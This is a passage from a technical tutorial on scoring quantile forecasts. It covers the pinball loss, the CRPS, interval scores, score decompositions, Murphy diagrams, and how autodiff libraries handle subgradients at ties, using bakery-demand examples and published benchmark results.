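A lower average may be luck. The standard check is a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. For each case it takes the difference between the two forecasters' losses, dᵢ, and then divides the average difference by its standard error:

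DM = d̄ / SE(d̄).

If the two expected losses are equal, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Working with loss differences helps because an unusual day tends to raise both forecasters' losses, and much of that shared increase cancels.

Suppose A's loss exceeds B's by 0.5 on average over 400 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 5. If the days are independent, the standard error is 5/√400 = 0.25 and DM is 2.0. If differences on neighbouring days have a correlation of 1/3, and the correlation fades geometrically as the days get further apart, the variance of the average doubles and DM falls to about 1.4, which is no longer significant. Such correlation is common, particularly when forecasts are made several days ahead and their periods overlap. Ehm and colleagues therefore use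 a standard error that allows for it.

The test also assumes that the expected difference is stable over time. If A was better before a change in the market and B after it, the average difference may be close to zero even though the two were never equally good. Testing many pairs of models can also produce false positives. Shchur and colleagues evaluate 21 models, which makes 210 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about ten pairs would still show a significant difference at the 5% level.

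Comparing forecasts of very high or very low quantiles takes many more cases than comparing forecasts of the median. Consider two forecasts of the 0.99-quantile of demand, 150 and 170 loaves. When demand is 150 or less, the lower forecast's loss is smaller by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. When demand is 170 or more, its loss is larger by 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. One day of high demand therefore offsets 99 days of demand at or below 150, so a few days can decide the comparison. In 127 independent weeks, about the length of Kim and colleagues' data, the probability that no outcome exceeds a correct 0.99-quantile is 28%. In that case, some forecast that was too low would have a smaller average loss than the correct one.

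Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, had a much longer record, of daily returns on a stock index future from 2008 to the start of 2022. That is roughly 3,500 trading days, but only about 35 returns should fall below a correct 1% quantile. They compared three forecasting methods:

- HAR, which uses price movements within each day;
- GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility;
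- historical simulation, which takes the quantile of the past 250 trading days.

HAR had the lowest average pinball loss. Its lead over historical simulation was significant at the 1% level, but its small lead over GARCH was not.

### Several levels at once

The pinball loss scores one quantile. To score a whole forecast distribution, one can average the loss over all levels. Doubling that average gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If G is the forecast's distribution function and q(τ) its τ-quantile, then

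CRPS = 2 ∫ ρ(y − q(τ)) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1 and ρ taken at level τ.

Most authors define the CRPS differently, as the integral over all values z of (G(z) − 1(y ≤ z))². This is the squared gap between the forecast distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The elementary losses, which score yes-or-no decisions at a threshold, show that the two definitions agree:

- At a threshold z below the outcome, a quantile forecast has elementary loss τ if it is at or below z, which is the case for levels up to G(z). Integrating τ from 0 to G(z) gives G(z)²/2.
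- At a threshold z at or above the outcome, a quantile forecast has elementary loss 1 − τ if it is above z, which is the case for levels beyond G(z). Integrating 1 − τ from G(z) to 1 gives (1 − G(z))²/2.

Doubling these gives the squared gap at each threshold, and adding up over thresholds gives the CRPS.

For example, if a forecast treats demand as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 loaves and the outcome is 60, the squared gap integrates to 7.20 below 60 and 2.13 above it, a total of 9.33. The pinball loss, with q(τ) = 100τ, integrates to 3.60 for levels up to 0.6 and 1.07 for the rest, a total of 4.67, which is half of 9.33.

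In practice forecasters supply a limited number of quantiles. With only the levels 0.1 to 0.9, the nine losses in this example add up to 45, so twice their average is 10 instead of 9.33. A denser grid of levels comes closer. *Tyan-WP* (2026), a paper on wind power, averages the loss over cases, forecast horizons and levels, and calls the result "average quantile loss". *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) adds up the losses at 201 levels to approximate the CRPS for forecasts of electricity demand and renewable generation. A sum differs from an average only by a constant factor, so it ranks forecasters the same way.

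Many forecasters report an interval instead. A central 80% interval runs from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile. More generally, a central interval from l to u leaves out a probability of α, half on each side. The interval score is its width plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. It is a rescaled sum of two pinball losses:

interval score = (2/α) × (loss of l at level α/2 + loss of u at level 1 − α/2).

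If an 80% interval runs from 60 to 100 loaves and demand is 120, the width is 40 and the penalty is 10 × 20 = 200, so the interval score is 240. The pinball losses at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are 0.1 × 60 = 6 and 0.9 × 20 = 18, and multiplying their sum by 2/0.2 = 10 also gives 240. The interval score therefore weights width so that the true quantiles minimize the expected score.

Epidemic forecasters often give a median and several central intervals. The weighted interval score combines them. For K intervals it is

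WIS = (½|y − median| + sum of (α/2) × interval score) / (K + ½).

The weights α/2 cancel the factor 2/α, and half the absolute error is the pinball loss of the median. The WIS is therefore twice the average pinball loss over all 2K + 1 quantiles, so it also approximates the CRPS. With a median forecast of 80 and the interval above, the WIS is (20 + 24)/1.5 = 29.3, which is twice the average of the pinball losses 6, 20 and 18.

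In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) used the WIS to compare their general forecasting model of the same name with RespiCast, a European ensemble of respiratory illness forecasts. The data covered 31 countries and 67 forecast dates from October 2024 to January 2026. Chronos-2 did about as well as the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons, although it had not been trained specifically for epidemics.

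Separate forecasts at several levels can also cross, for instance when a forecaster's median is 110 and the 0.6-quantile is 100. Sorting them into increasing order never increases the unweighted sum of pinball losses. If demand is 100, sorting reduces the sum from 5 to 4. But Kim and colleagues show that sorting can increase a weighted sum. If the 0.6 level counts double, the loss rises from 5 to 8.

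### A current benchmark

The main probabilistic ranking in fev-bench uses the scaled quantile loss. For each value to forecast, this loss is twice the sum of the pinball losses at levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, divided by the series' scale. Averaging over time steps and series gives one number per task.

Shchur and colleagues summarise each model's losses on the 100 tasks in two ways. The win rate is the share of task-by-task comparisons with other models in which the model has the lower loss. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean, across tasks, of the model's loss divided by that of a baseline called Seasonal Naive. With a geometric mean, halving the loss on one task offsets doubling it on another. Selected results are below.

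| Model | Type | Win rate (%) | Skill score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | pretrained | 91.4 | 47.3 |
| TiRex | pretrained | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | pretrained | 79.6 | 42.2 |
| TFT | neural network trained for each task | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| Statistical ensemble | combination of classical methods | 45.5 | 20.7 |
| CatBoost | decision trees trained for each task | 34.4 | 23.0 |
| Seasonal Naive | baseline | 19.6 | 0.0 |

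The statistical ensemble has a higher win rate than CatBoost but a lower skill score, because a win rate ignores the size of each win. A win rate also depends on which other forecasters are included. Chronos-2's win rate is 8.1 points above TiRex's in this table, but 7.2 points above it in Ansari and colleagues' comparison, which includes a different set of forecasters. The lead in skill is 4.7 points in both.

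To test whether the ranking depends on the choice of tasks, Shchur and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 100 tasks, with replacement, from the original 100 and recomputed the results. Chronos-2 stayed ahead of every other model with high confidence, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 could easily have swapped places. This procedure treats the tasks as a random draw from a wider population, but they were hand-picked. The benchmark's lead authors also built Chronos-2, so results from an unrelated team would be useful. Because the quantile levels stop at 0.1 and 0.9, the ranking is weak evidence about forecasts of rare extremes.

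### Why coverage is not enough

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall at or below the forecast quantile. It is easy to explain and should be close to the quantile level, so people often use it to judge quantile forecasts. But a forecaster can achieve the right coverage without knowing anything useful about the day ahead.

In an example from Ehm and colleagues, each day's outcome is normal with standard deviation 1 around a mean that varies from day to day as a standard normal variable. The "perfect" forecaster knows each day's mean and reports the 0.9-quantile, which is 1.28 above it. The "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, which has a standard deviation of √2, and reports 1.81 every day. Both have coverage of exactly 90%. Their expected pinball losses are 0.176 and 0.248, so the perfect forecaster has a skill of 29% relative to the climatological forecaster.

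Much worse forecasts can also pass a coverage check. A forecaster who predicts a million loaves on nine days out of ten and a negative number on the tenth has 90% coverage but an enormous pinball loss.

Real forecasts show the same effect in a milder form. Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting the 0.9-quantile of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the American Northwest, over 5,136 hours. Both had coverage close to the intended 90%, with 89.7% for a method that used weather regimes and 90.9% for a simple autoregressive one. The weather-regime method achieved nearly the same coverage with lower forecasts, averaging 9.2 metres per second against 9.7, and had the lower loss.

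Biased forecasts can also score well. In a 2024 contest, entrants forecast the combined output of a British offshore wind farm and the solar panels of East England. The score was the average pinball loss over nine quantile levels and the 48 half-hours of each day, as *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) explains. According to *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (2025), most of the top five teams had well-calibrated forecasts, but one team, UI BUD, achieved a competitive score despite substantial bias.

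### Splitting the average loss

A biased forecaster can score well by being good at telling high days from low ones. To separate the two qualities, Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, write the average loss as

average loss = MCB − DSC + UNC.

Two comparison forecasts define the terms. The best constant forecast is the τ-quantile of all the outcomes. The recalibrated forecast replaces each forecast with the τ-quantile of the outcomes that tend to occur when that forecast is made.

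- Uncertainty (UNC) is the average loss of the best constant. It measures how hard the outcomes are to predict without any information and is the same for every forecaster.
- Discrimination (DSC) is the amount by which recalibration improves on that constant. It is high when the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones.
- Miscalibration (MCB) is the amount by which recalibration improves on the original forecasts. It is zero when users can take the forecasts at face value.

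In Ehm and colleagues' example, both forecasters have zero miscalibration, and the uncertainty is 0.248. Discrimination is 0.073 for the perfect forecaster and zero for the constant one.

With real data, Gneiting and Resin recalibrate by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function of the forecast that has the lowest average loss. The method sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each outcome as its own recalibrated value. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it pools the two groups and gives both the τ-quantile of their combined outcomes. It repeats this until no value is out of order. Here are five days of median forecasts:

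| Forecast | Outcome | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 | 65 |
| 70 | 85 | 75 |
| 80 | 75 | 75 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 |

The outcomes 85 and 75 are in the wrong order, so the second and third days are pooled and share a median. Any number from 75 to 85 is a valid median, and the table uses the smallest. The last two days are pooled in the same way. The average pinball loss at level 0.5 is 4.0 for the original forecasts, 1.5 for the recalibrated ones and 4.5 for the best constant forecast, 85. Miscalibration is therefore 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5, discrimination is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0 and uncertainty is 4.5. Together they give the original forecasts' average loss, 2.5 − 3.0 + 4.5 = 4.0.

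Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative here, because isotonic regression picks the non-decreasing function of the forecasts with the lowest average pinball loss. The functions it chooses from include the one that leaves the forecasts unchanged and those that replace them all with a constant. With only five days of data, this flexibility also lets the method fit noise, which accounts for much of the apparent miscalibration.

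Gneiting and Resin also propose the ratio (DSC − MCB)/UNC, which equals the skill score relative to the best constant. In this example it is 0.5/4.5, or 11%. This baseline is demanding because nobody could have known the best constant in advance.

Dimitriadis and Puke add tests for whether two forecasters differ in one of the terms. They recalibrate with a straight line instead of an isotonic curve, partly because the line is less prone to overfitting and its statistical behaviour is easier to work out. Under mild conditions, the terms still cannot be negative. The tests account for both the limited number of cases and the uncertainty in the fitted line. An estimated term behaves differently when its true value is zero, and the correction for this can make the tests conservative.

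For the forecasts of the 1% quantile of index returns, the decomposition looks like this:

| Method | Calibration test, p-value | Average loss | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.003 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 |
| GARCH | 0.006 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 |
| Historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 |

Only historical simulation passes the calibration test, but it has by far the highest loss. Its forecasts react slowly when a crisis begins, so they discriminate poorly, and this raises the loss more than their better calibration lowers it. Bank regulators rely heavily on calibration tests, so they could accept the worst of the three methods and reject the best. Dimitriadis and Puke criticize current rules for this reason, and the table supports their criticism.

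Testing the terms separately can also reveal differences that a test of the total loss misses. In a comparison of mean forecasts, not quantile forecasts, of US inflation, professional forecasters had a slightly lower loss than consumers, but the difference was typically not significant. The new test did find a significant difference in discrimination.

### When another loss reverses the ranking

The ranking of two forecasters can change when another consistent loss replaces the pinball loss. Suppose demand is 20 loaves on a quiet day and 200 on a busy one. Forecaster A gives medians of 20 and 170, and forecaster B gives 10 and 190. The average pinball loss is 7.5 for A and 5 for B. Applying the pinball loss to the logarithms of forecast and outcome, so that only their ratio matters, gives averages of 0.04 for A and 0.19 for B. B has the higher loss on this scale because its quiet-day forecast,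 though only 10 loaves too low, was half of the actual demand.

A Murphy diagram, which Ehm and colleagues introduced under that name, shows where such reversals come from by plotting each forecaster's average elementary loss against the threshold. In this example, a curve has height 0.25 wherever the forecaster is on the wrong side of the threshold on one of the two days, and is zero elsewhere. A's curve is at 0.25 from 170 to 200, and B's is at 0.25 from 10 to 20 and from 190 to 200. The area under each curve is the average pinball loss, which is 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 for A and 20 × 0.25 = 5 for B. Any other consistent loss weights the thresholds differently. Taking logarithms gives more weight to low thresholds, so B's error between 10 and 20 counts for more.

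If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every consistent loss. For a finite data set, it is enough to compare the curves at the forecasts and outcomes, because the curves change only there. If the curves cross, each forecaster does better than the other under some consistent loss.

If two forecasters each report the true quantile given what they know, and one knows everything the other does, the better-informed one has the lower expected loss under every consistent loss. The ranking can depend on the choice of loss when the better-informed forecaster uses its extra knowledge badly. For example, Ehm and colleagues' "unfocused" forecaster knows each day's mean but mixes in a second distribution, shifted up or down by 2 at random. At level 0.9, its curve crosses that of the constant forecaster, who knows nothing about the day.

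Because a difference between two curves may be due to chance, Ehm and colleagues draw confidence bands around it, based on a Diebold–Mariano test at each threshold. Each band covers only one threshold, so with many thresholds some will probably exclude zero by chance. Yen and Yen (2018), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles*, test all thresholds together. Their null hypothesis is that a benchmark forecast is at least as good as its competitor at every threshold. A rejection means the competitor is better under at least some consistent losses. Failing to reject is weaker evidence, since there may be too little data to detect a difference.

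### One forecast for every consistent loss

A forecaster who serves many users may not know which loss matters to them. Kim and colleagues address this with omniprediction, a method of producing a single set of quantile forecasts that does nearly as well as the best available forecaster under every consistent loss. The best forecaster may differ between losses.

The method starts from B base forecasters, N levels and a grid of m possible thresholds. In each round it works as follows:

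1. It holds a weight for every combination of threshold, level and base forecaster.
2. It chooses quantile forecasts that keep the weighted sum of its excess elementary losses, relative to the base forecasters, as low as possible in the worst case over outcomes.
3. Once the outcome is known, it raises the weights of the combinations where it did worse than the base forecaster, so that the next forecast pays more attention to them.

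The grid keeps the problem finite because, if all forecasts and outcomes lie on it, one threshold between each pair of neighbouring grid points is enough to represent every consistent loss. The method must sometimes choose at random between two nearby values, but its quantiles never cross.

After T rounds, for every consistent loss that never exceeds 1 and every base forecaster, the method's average expected loss is above that forecaster's by at most

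2(c + 1/c) √(ln(mNB)/T),

where the constant c sets how quickly the weights react. The bound is smallest at c = 1. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent, and requires no assumption that the future resembles the past. The comparison is with single base forecasters, however, and not with the best weighted average of them.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 127 weeks of COVID-19 hospitalisations, from December 2020 to June 2023. They used forecasts that 18 research groups had made during the pandemic at 23 quantile levels. The 50 states, the District of Columbia and the national total, each forecast one to four weeks ahead, gave 208 series. The guarantee is uninformative on so short a record, so the method can be judged only by its results. With 500 grid points and c = 1, the bound is about 1.24, while no loss in the class can exceed 1. Reducing the bound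 to 0.1 would take more than 370 years of weekly data.

Across the states, the new method generally did better than two ensembles that researchers had built during the pandemic, both on total pinball loss and on the largest shortfall at any threshold and level. The gaps were wider at longer horizons. Hedge-QL, a combined forecast that learns its weights from the pinball loss separately at each level, was more competitive. The new method had only a small advantage over Hedge-QL on the largest shortfall, which the new method is designed to control. Its advantage on pinball loss was larger, especially three and four weeks ahead. On the national series, the two performed similarly on the largest shortfall.

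In the main comparison, Kim and colleagues tried 14 settings of c for their own method and 17 settings for Hedge-QL, and reported the best for each measure. Choosing settings in hindsight helped both methods, while the two pandemic ensembles had no such help. With c fixed at 1, the new method still did at least as well as both ensembles on the largest shortfall in the national series, which suggests that tuning does not explain the whole advantage. The 208 series also provide much less evidence than 208 independent series would, because they follow the same waves of the same disease.

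## The point of zero error: subgradients and ties

Methods that learn a quantile forecast from past outcomes usually adjust it using the slope of the pinball loss. If the slope is negative, a higher forecast would have had a lower loss, so the method raises the forecast. This rule is undefined at zero error, where the loss has a different slope on each side.

### Two slopes at one point

A function has a derivative at a point if the change in its value, divided by the signed change in its input, approaches the same number from both sides. The pinball loss has no derivative at the kink because this ratio is τ for every increase in the error from zero and τ − 1 for every decrease.

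A forecaster chooses the forecast q, and raising q lowers the error u, so the slopes in q have the opposite sign to the slopes in u. For example, if demand turns out to be 100 loaves, the loss at level 0.9 is 0.9 for a forecast of 99, zero for 100 and 0.1 for 101. The slope in q is therefore −0.9 just below 100 and 0.1 just above it.

Subgradients extend the idea of a slope to such points. A subgradient of a convex function f at q is the slope g of any line that touches the graph at q and nowhere lies above it. As Royer writes in *Optimization for ML*, a set of lecture slides, this means that

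f(z) ≥ f(q) + g(z − q) for every z.

The subdifferential is the set of all subgradients at q. Jean Jacques Moreau and R. Tyrrell Rockafellar introduced it in the early 1960s. Where f has a derivative, that derivative is the only subgradient.

At a tie, where q = y, the pinball loss is zero and the inequality gives two conditions. For a forecast z above y, the loss is (1 − τ)(z − y), which is at least g(z − y) only if g ≤ 1 − τ. For z below y, the loss is τ(y − z), which is at least −g(y − z) only if g ≥ −τ. The subdifferential of the pinball loss in the forecast q is therefore

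- −τ alone, if q is below y;
- 1 − τ alone, if q is above y;
- the whole interval from −τ to 1 − τ, if q equals y.

The interval always has length 1. Any number in it can be written as λ − τ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is the share of the tie that counts as an outcome below the forecast. The tie counts as an outcome above the forecast when λ = 0, as one below when λ = 1, and as half of each when λ = ½.

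A subgradient step need not reduce the loss. Learning methods typically multiply the subgradient by a step size η and subtract the result from the forecast. Suppose the forecast of 100 loaves was exactly right and η is 10. The subgradient −0.9 moves the forecast up to 109, where the loss for the same demand is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The subgradient 0.1 moves it down to 99, where the loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Only the subgradient zero keeps the forecast at 100, where the loss is zero.

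### The optimality condition

A forecast q minimises a convex function f exactly when zero belongs to the subdifferential of f at q. This is because setting the subgradient g to zero turns the subgradient inequality into f(z) ≥ f(q) for every z, which is the definition of a minimum. When f is differentiable everywhere, this is the rule that the slope is zero at the minimum.

With several outcomes, a subgradient of the total loss is the sum of one subgradient from each outcome. Take the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 at τ = 0.5. Each outcome below the forecast contributes 0.5 to the total slope, and each outcome above it contributes −0.5. For a forecast just below 3, two outcomes are below and three are above, so the total slope is −0.5. Just above 3, three are below and two are above, so the slope changes to 0.5 without ever being zero. At 3, the contributions of the other four outcomes cancel, and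 the outcome equal to the forecast contributes any value from −0.5 to 0.5. That interval contains zero, so the sample median, 3, minimises the total loss. The minimum is 5.5, compared with 6 for forecasts of 2 or 4.

For other levels, the earlier condition for a minimum, P(Y < q) ≤ τ ≤ P(Y ≤ q), applies to the sample too. If k of n outcomes are below q and m are equal to it, the condition is

k ≤ nτ ≤ k + m.

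If nτ is not a whole number, no forecast with m = 0 can satisfy this, so the minimum must be at a data point. At τ = 0.9 the five outcomes give nτ = 4.5, so the only minimiser is 10, with four outcomes below it and one equal to it. If nτ is a whole number, the minimum can be a flat stretch with a data point at each end.

### Fitted lines pass through data points

Quantile regression has the same property. Suppose the bakery sells more when there are market stalls outside, and has these records for four days:

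| Stalls | Demand | Median line, 50 + 10 × stalls | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The line in the third column minimises the total pinball loss at τ = 0.5, and it passes exactly through the first and last points. Checking this requires subgradients for both coefficients. Raising the intercept by one raises every forecast by one. Raising the coefficient on stalls by one raises each forecast by the number of stalls. If s₁ and s₄ are the values for the two ties, the conditions are

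s₁ − 0.5 + 0.5 + s₄ = 0 and (0 × s₁) − (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.5) + 3s₄ = 0.

The solution is s₁ = 1/6 and s₄ = −1/6. Both are strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, so the line is optimal. The two ties need different values. A program that gave every tie the value −0.5 would find a total slope of −1 for each coefficient and step away from the best line.

Some best line goes through two points. If a best line goes through only one, it can rotate about that point without changing the total loss until it hits a second. No error changes sign during this rotation, so the loss changes at a constant rate as the slope changes. That rate must be zero, because otherwise rotating one way or the other would reduce the loss. In general, a quantile regression with p coefficients has a best fit through at least p data points, provided that the data are varied enough to determine the coefficients.

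*Finite-Sample Distribution Theory and Efficient Large-Scale Inference for Online Quantile Regression* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the loss over a data set has no derivative wherever the fit passes exactly through an outcome. A method that looks for a point with zero derivative would therefore usually miss the minimum on a finite sample.

### Why ties usually don't matter for a continuous outcome

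With five outcomes, the slope of the average loss jumps by 0.2 at each data point, and with a thousand distinct outcomes it jumps by 0.001. For a continuous distribution the jumps disappear, and the slope of the expected loss is F(q) − τ, as before. The loss for each possible outcome still has a kink where q equals that outcome, but any single outcome has probability zero, so its kink adds no jump to the slope of the expected loss.

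The value at a tie drops out of the average for the same reason. If a method uses the value s at ties, its average subgradient at q is

(1 − τ) P(Y < q) + s P(Y = q) − τ P(Y > q).

When P(Y = q) is zero, s has no effect. Wei and colleagues assume that the outcome has a bounded density around its quantile, which rules out atoms there, so their results do not depend on the value at ties.

The fitted line could have ties on two days out of four because the fit used the demand on those days. A forecast for a fifth day has to be made before that day's demand is known, so if demand is continuous, the forecast has zero probability of being exactly right. The same applies to methods that update after each new outcome, but methods that go over the same data until they reach the minimum can produce ties, like the fitted line, and have to deal with the kink.

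Recorded outcomes are never perfectly continuous, so ties occur. For example, if a bakery's daily demand is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, a whole-number forecast at the 0.9-quantile ties with demand on nearly 2% of days. Rounding in computer arithmetic adds a few more ties. In the 32-bit format that PyTorch, a library for training models, uses by default, neighbouring numbers just below 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so a forecast and an outcome that differ by less than that can be stored as the same number. But because the subdifferential at a tie has length 1, choosing a different valid value there changes the average subgradient by at most P(Y = q). A 2% chance of a tie can therefore shift it by at most 0.02.

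### An outcome that is often zero

The subgradient chosen at zero error matters more if the outcome often takes one exact value and the forecast is likely to be at that value. Suppose a cake gets no orders on 60% of days and at least one order on the other days. At τ = 0.5, the expected loss has a slope of −0.5 just below a forecast of zero and 0.1 just above it, so the best forecast is zero.

At that forecast, 40% of outcomes are above and contribute −0.5 each, and 60% are ties. The average subgradient is

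0.6s − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6s − 0.2,

which is zero only if s = 1/3. In terms of λ, five sixths of the ties have to count as outcomes below the forecast and one sixth as outcomes above. In general the balancing share is

λ = (τ − P(Y < q)) / P(Y = q).

A learning method cannot use this value because it depends on the distribution the method is trying to learn about, so in practice programmers choose a fixed rule. The table shows what happens under four rules if the forecast starts at the optimum and each step uses the average subgradient with a step size of 1.

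| Value at a tie | Average subgradient at 0 | Forecasts, starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (tie counts as above) | −0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, … |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0, … |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, … |
| 0.5 (tie counts as below) | 0.1 | 0, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, … |

If ties count as outcomes above the forecast, the forecast rises from zero. Days without orders are then no longer ties, and they lower the forecast by 0.1 a step until it returns to zero. If ties count as outcomes below the forecast, it falls to −0.1, a negative number of cakes, then jumps to 0.4 and gradually falls back. In both cases the forecast keeps leaving zero, the best value, and returning to it.

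The expected loss is only 0.05 above the minimum at both 0.5 and −0.1. Dividing the step size by ten also makes the cycle ten times narrower, so a method whose steps shrink over time can still settle at zero. A fixed rule does not move the optimum as long as its value lies within the subdifferential, but it does change how the forecast behaves near the optimum and on which side it mostly stays.

In practice, methods usually update the forecast after each outcome, so it moves even with the balancing value. A day without orders lowers it by a third of the step size, and a day with orders raises it by half the step size. These moves cancel only on average. A rule that uses the value zero leaves the forecast unchanged on the 60% of days without orders and raises it by half the step size on the others.

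### Conventions in published methods

Published methods treat ties differently, often without comment. Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, propose a market in which forecasters sell quantile forecasts, for example of wind power, and an operator combines them. The operator's updates use a subgradient because the loss has no derivative at zero error. Their formula gives a tie the slope −τ, the same as for an outcome above the forecast, and they then apply the chain rule to get slopes for the weights. The choice could matter for wind power because a turbine produces nothing in still air and its full capacity over a range of strong winds, so the distribution of outcomes has atoms at those two limits.

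Wei and colleagues also use −τ at a tie in their 2026 paper, but three of the four authors had made the opposite choice a year earlier. In *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent Quantile Estimators*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) lower the estimate when an outcome equals it, so the subgradient at a tie is 1 − τ. This simplifies the formulas because the average subgradient is then exactly F(q) − τ, the right-hand slope of the expected loss, whether or not the outcome has atoms. Using −τ at ties instead gives P(Y < q) − τ, the left-hand slope.

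Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, in effect use a subgradient of zero at a tie. They wanted to give some examples much more weight than others without overshooting the outcome. Their update moves the forecast towards the outcome and stops if it gets there, so a forecast that already equals the outcome does not move. They justify this by noting that the subdifferential at the kink contains zero. Their formula for the loss groups ties with outcomes below the forecast, so inferring the subgradient from the formula alone would give the wrong answer.

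| Method | Slope in q at a tie | Share of the tie counted as below (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Vitali and Pinson | −τ | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | −τ | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2025 | 1 − τ | 1 |
| Karampatziakis and Langford | 0 | τ |

All of these are valid subgradients, and for a continuous outcome there is little reason to prefer one over another. When there are many ties, a paper should state its convention, because someone who reproduces the method with a different convention may get different forecasts.

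### What software returns

Many programmers never choose a convention. They write down the loss and let a library compute the slope by automatic differentiation, which breaks the formula into elementary operations such as multiplication and taking a maximum, finds a slope for each, and combines them with the chain rule. The slope at a tie depends on how the programmer wrote the loss, even though every version gives the same loss for every error.

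According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the library uses the subgradient of smallest norm where an elementary operation is convex but has no derivative. Applied to the pinball loss as a whole, this rule would give zero at zero error. But PyTorch applies it to each operation separately, so the gradient it computes for the whole loss can be nonzero.

When the loss is written as max(τu, (τ − 1)u), the two arguments are equal at u = 0. PyTorch's `maximum` then gives each argument half of the gradient, as a reply in the forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions* explains. This equal split has the smallest norm of all the ways to divide a weight of 1 between the two arguments. The slope in u is therefore ½τ + ½(τ − 1) = τ − ½, and the slope in q is ½ − τ. At level 0.9 the slope in q is −0.4, so gradient descent still raises an exactly correct forecast.

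TensorFlow handles the same operation differently. Its source code, as shown on Code Climate, assigns the entire gradient to the first argument when the two are equal. The slope in q is therefore −τ if τu comes first and 1 − τ if (τ − 1)u comes first. Swapping two arguments that look interchangeable thus moves the slope from one end of the interval to the other.

PyTorch also has functions that take the maximum of a whole array. According to the *torch.amax* documentation, amax divides the slope evenly between equal values, while max, when it works along one axis, sends all of it to the single element whose position it returns. At zero error, a programmer who stacks τu and (τ − 1)u in an array gets ½ − τ from amax and one of the two end values from max. A reply in another forum thread, *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, says the developers cannot remove this inconsistency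 because of backward compatibility.

The loss also equals τ relu(u) + (1 − τ) relu(−u), where relu(x) is x for positive x and zero otherwise. JAX, a library for numerical computing, sets the slope of relu at zero to 0. PyTorch does the same, since 0 is the smallest subgradient of relu there. Both terms then have slope zero at a tie, so the loss does too. But if a PyTorch programmer replaces each relu with the general maximum function, taking the larger of x and 0, each replacement has slope ½ at zero, and the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast is again ½ − τ.

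The indicator form of the loss is u(τ − 1(u < 0)). TensorFlow's source code marks comparisons such as u < 0 as not differentiable, so the library treats the bracket as a constant and returns its value as the slope in u. At a tie, u < 0 is false, so the slope in u is τ and the slope in q is −τ. If the form uses u ≤ 0 instead, the comparison is true at a tie and the slope in q is 1 − τ.

| How the loss is written | Library | Slope in q at a tie | At τ = 0.9 |
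|---|---|---|---|
| max(τu, (τ − 1)u) | PyTorch | ½ − τ | −0.4 |
| max(τu, (τ − 1)u) | TensorFlow | −τ | −0.9 |
| max((τ − 1)u, τu) | TensorFlow | 1 − τ | 0.1 |
| τ relu(u) + (1 − τ) relu(−u) | JAX, PyTorch | 0 | 0 |
| u(τ − 1(u < 0)) | TensorFlow | −τ | −0.9 |
| u(τ − 1(u ≤ 0)) | TensorFlow | 1 − τ | 0.1 |

Every value in the table lies between −τ and 1 − τ, so each is a subgradient at every level. The max form always gives a subgradient because any weighted average of the slopes of the two tied lines is a subgradient of their maximum. The two-ramp form does too, because it adds subgradients of convex functions with positive weights. The indicator form returns the slope of one of the two arms, which is also a subgradient.

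However, automatic differentiation can return an invalid value for some ways of writing the loss. The expression u − relu(u) + relu(−u) is zero for every u, so adding five times this expression to the two-ramp form leaves the loss unchanged. But at u = 0 the library uses a slope of 1 for the first term and 0 for the other two, so the computed slope of the loss in q is −5, far outside the interval. This example is contrived, but a similar cancellation could be hard to spot in a longer formula.

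For data with many exact ties, the indicator form is probably the safest choice, because the comparison sign shows which convention applies. A programmer who wants ties to leave the forecast unchanged can use the two-ramp form with the library's built-in relu. Evaluating the slope once at u = 0 confirms either choice.

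## Stochastic subgradient descent for a quantile

Stochastic subgradient descent takes one subgradient step, with step size η, after each new outcome. It is called stochastic because each step depends on the loss for a single random outcome, not on the expected loss.

### The update

For a single quantile, the rule has two cases:

- if the outcome is above the forecast, raise the forecast by ητ;
- otherwise, lower it by η(1 − τ).

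Suppose the bakery forecasts the 0.9-quantile of demand, starts at 90 loaves and uses η = 10. The forecast then goes up by 9 or down by 1.

| Day | Forecast | Demand | Change | Next forecast |
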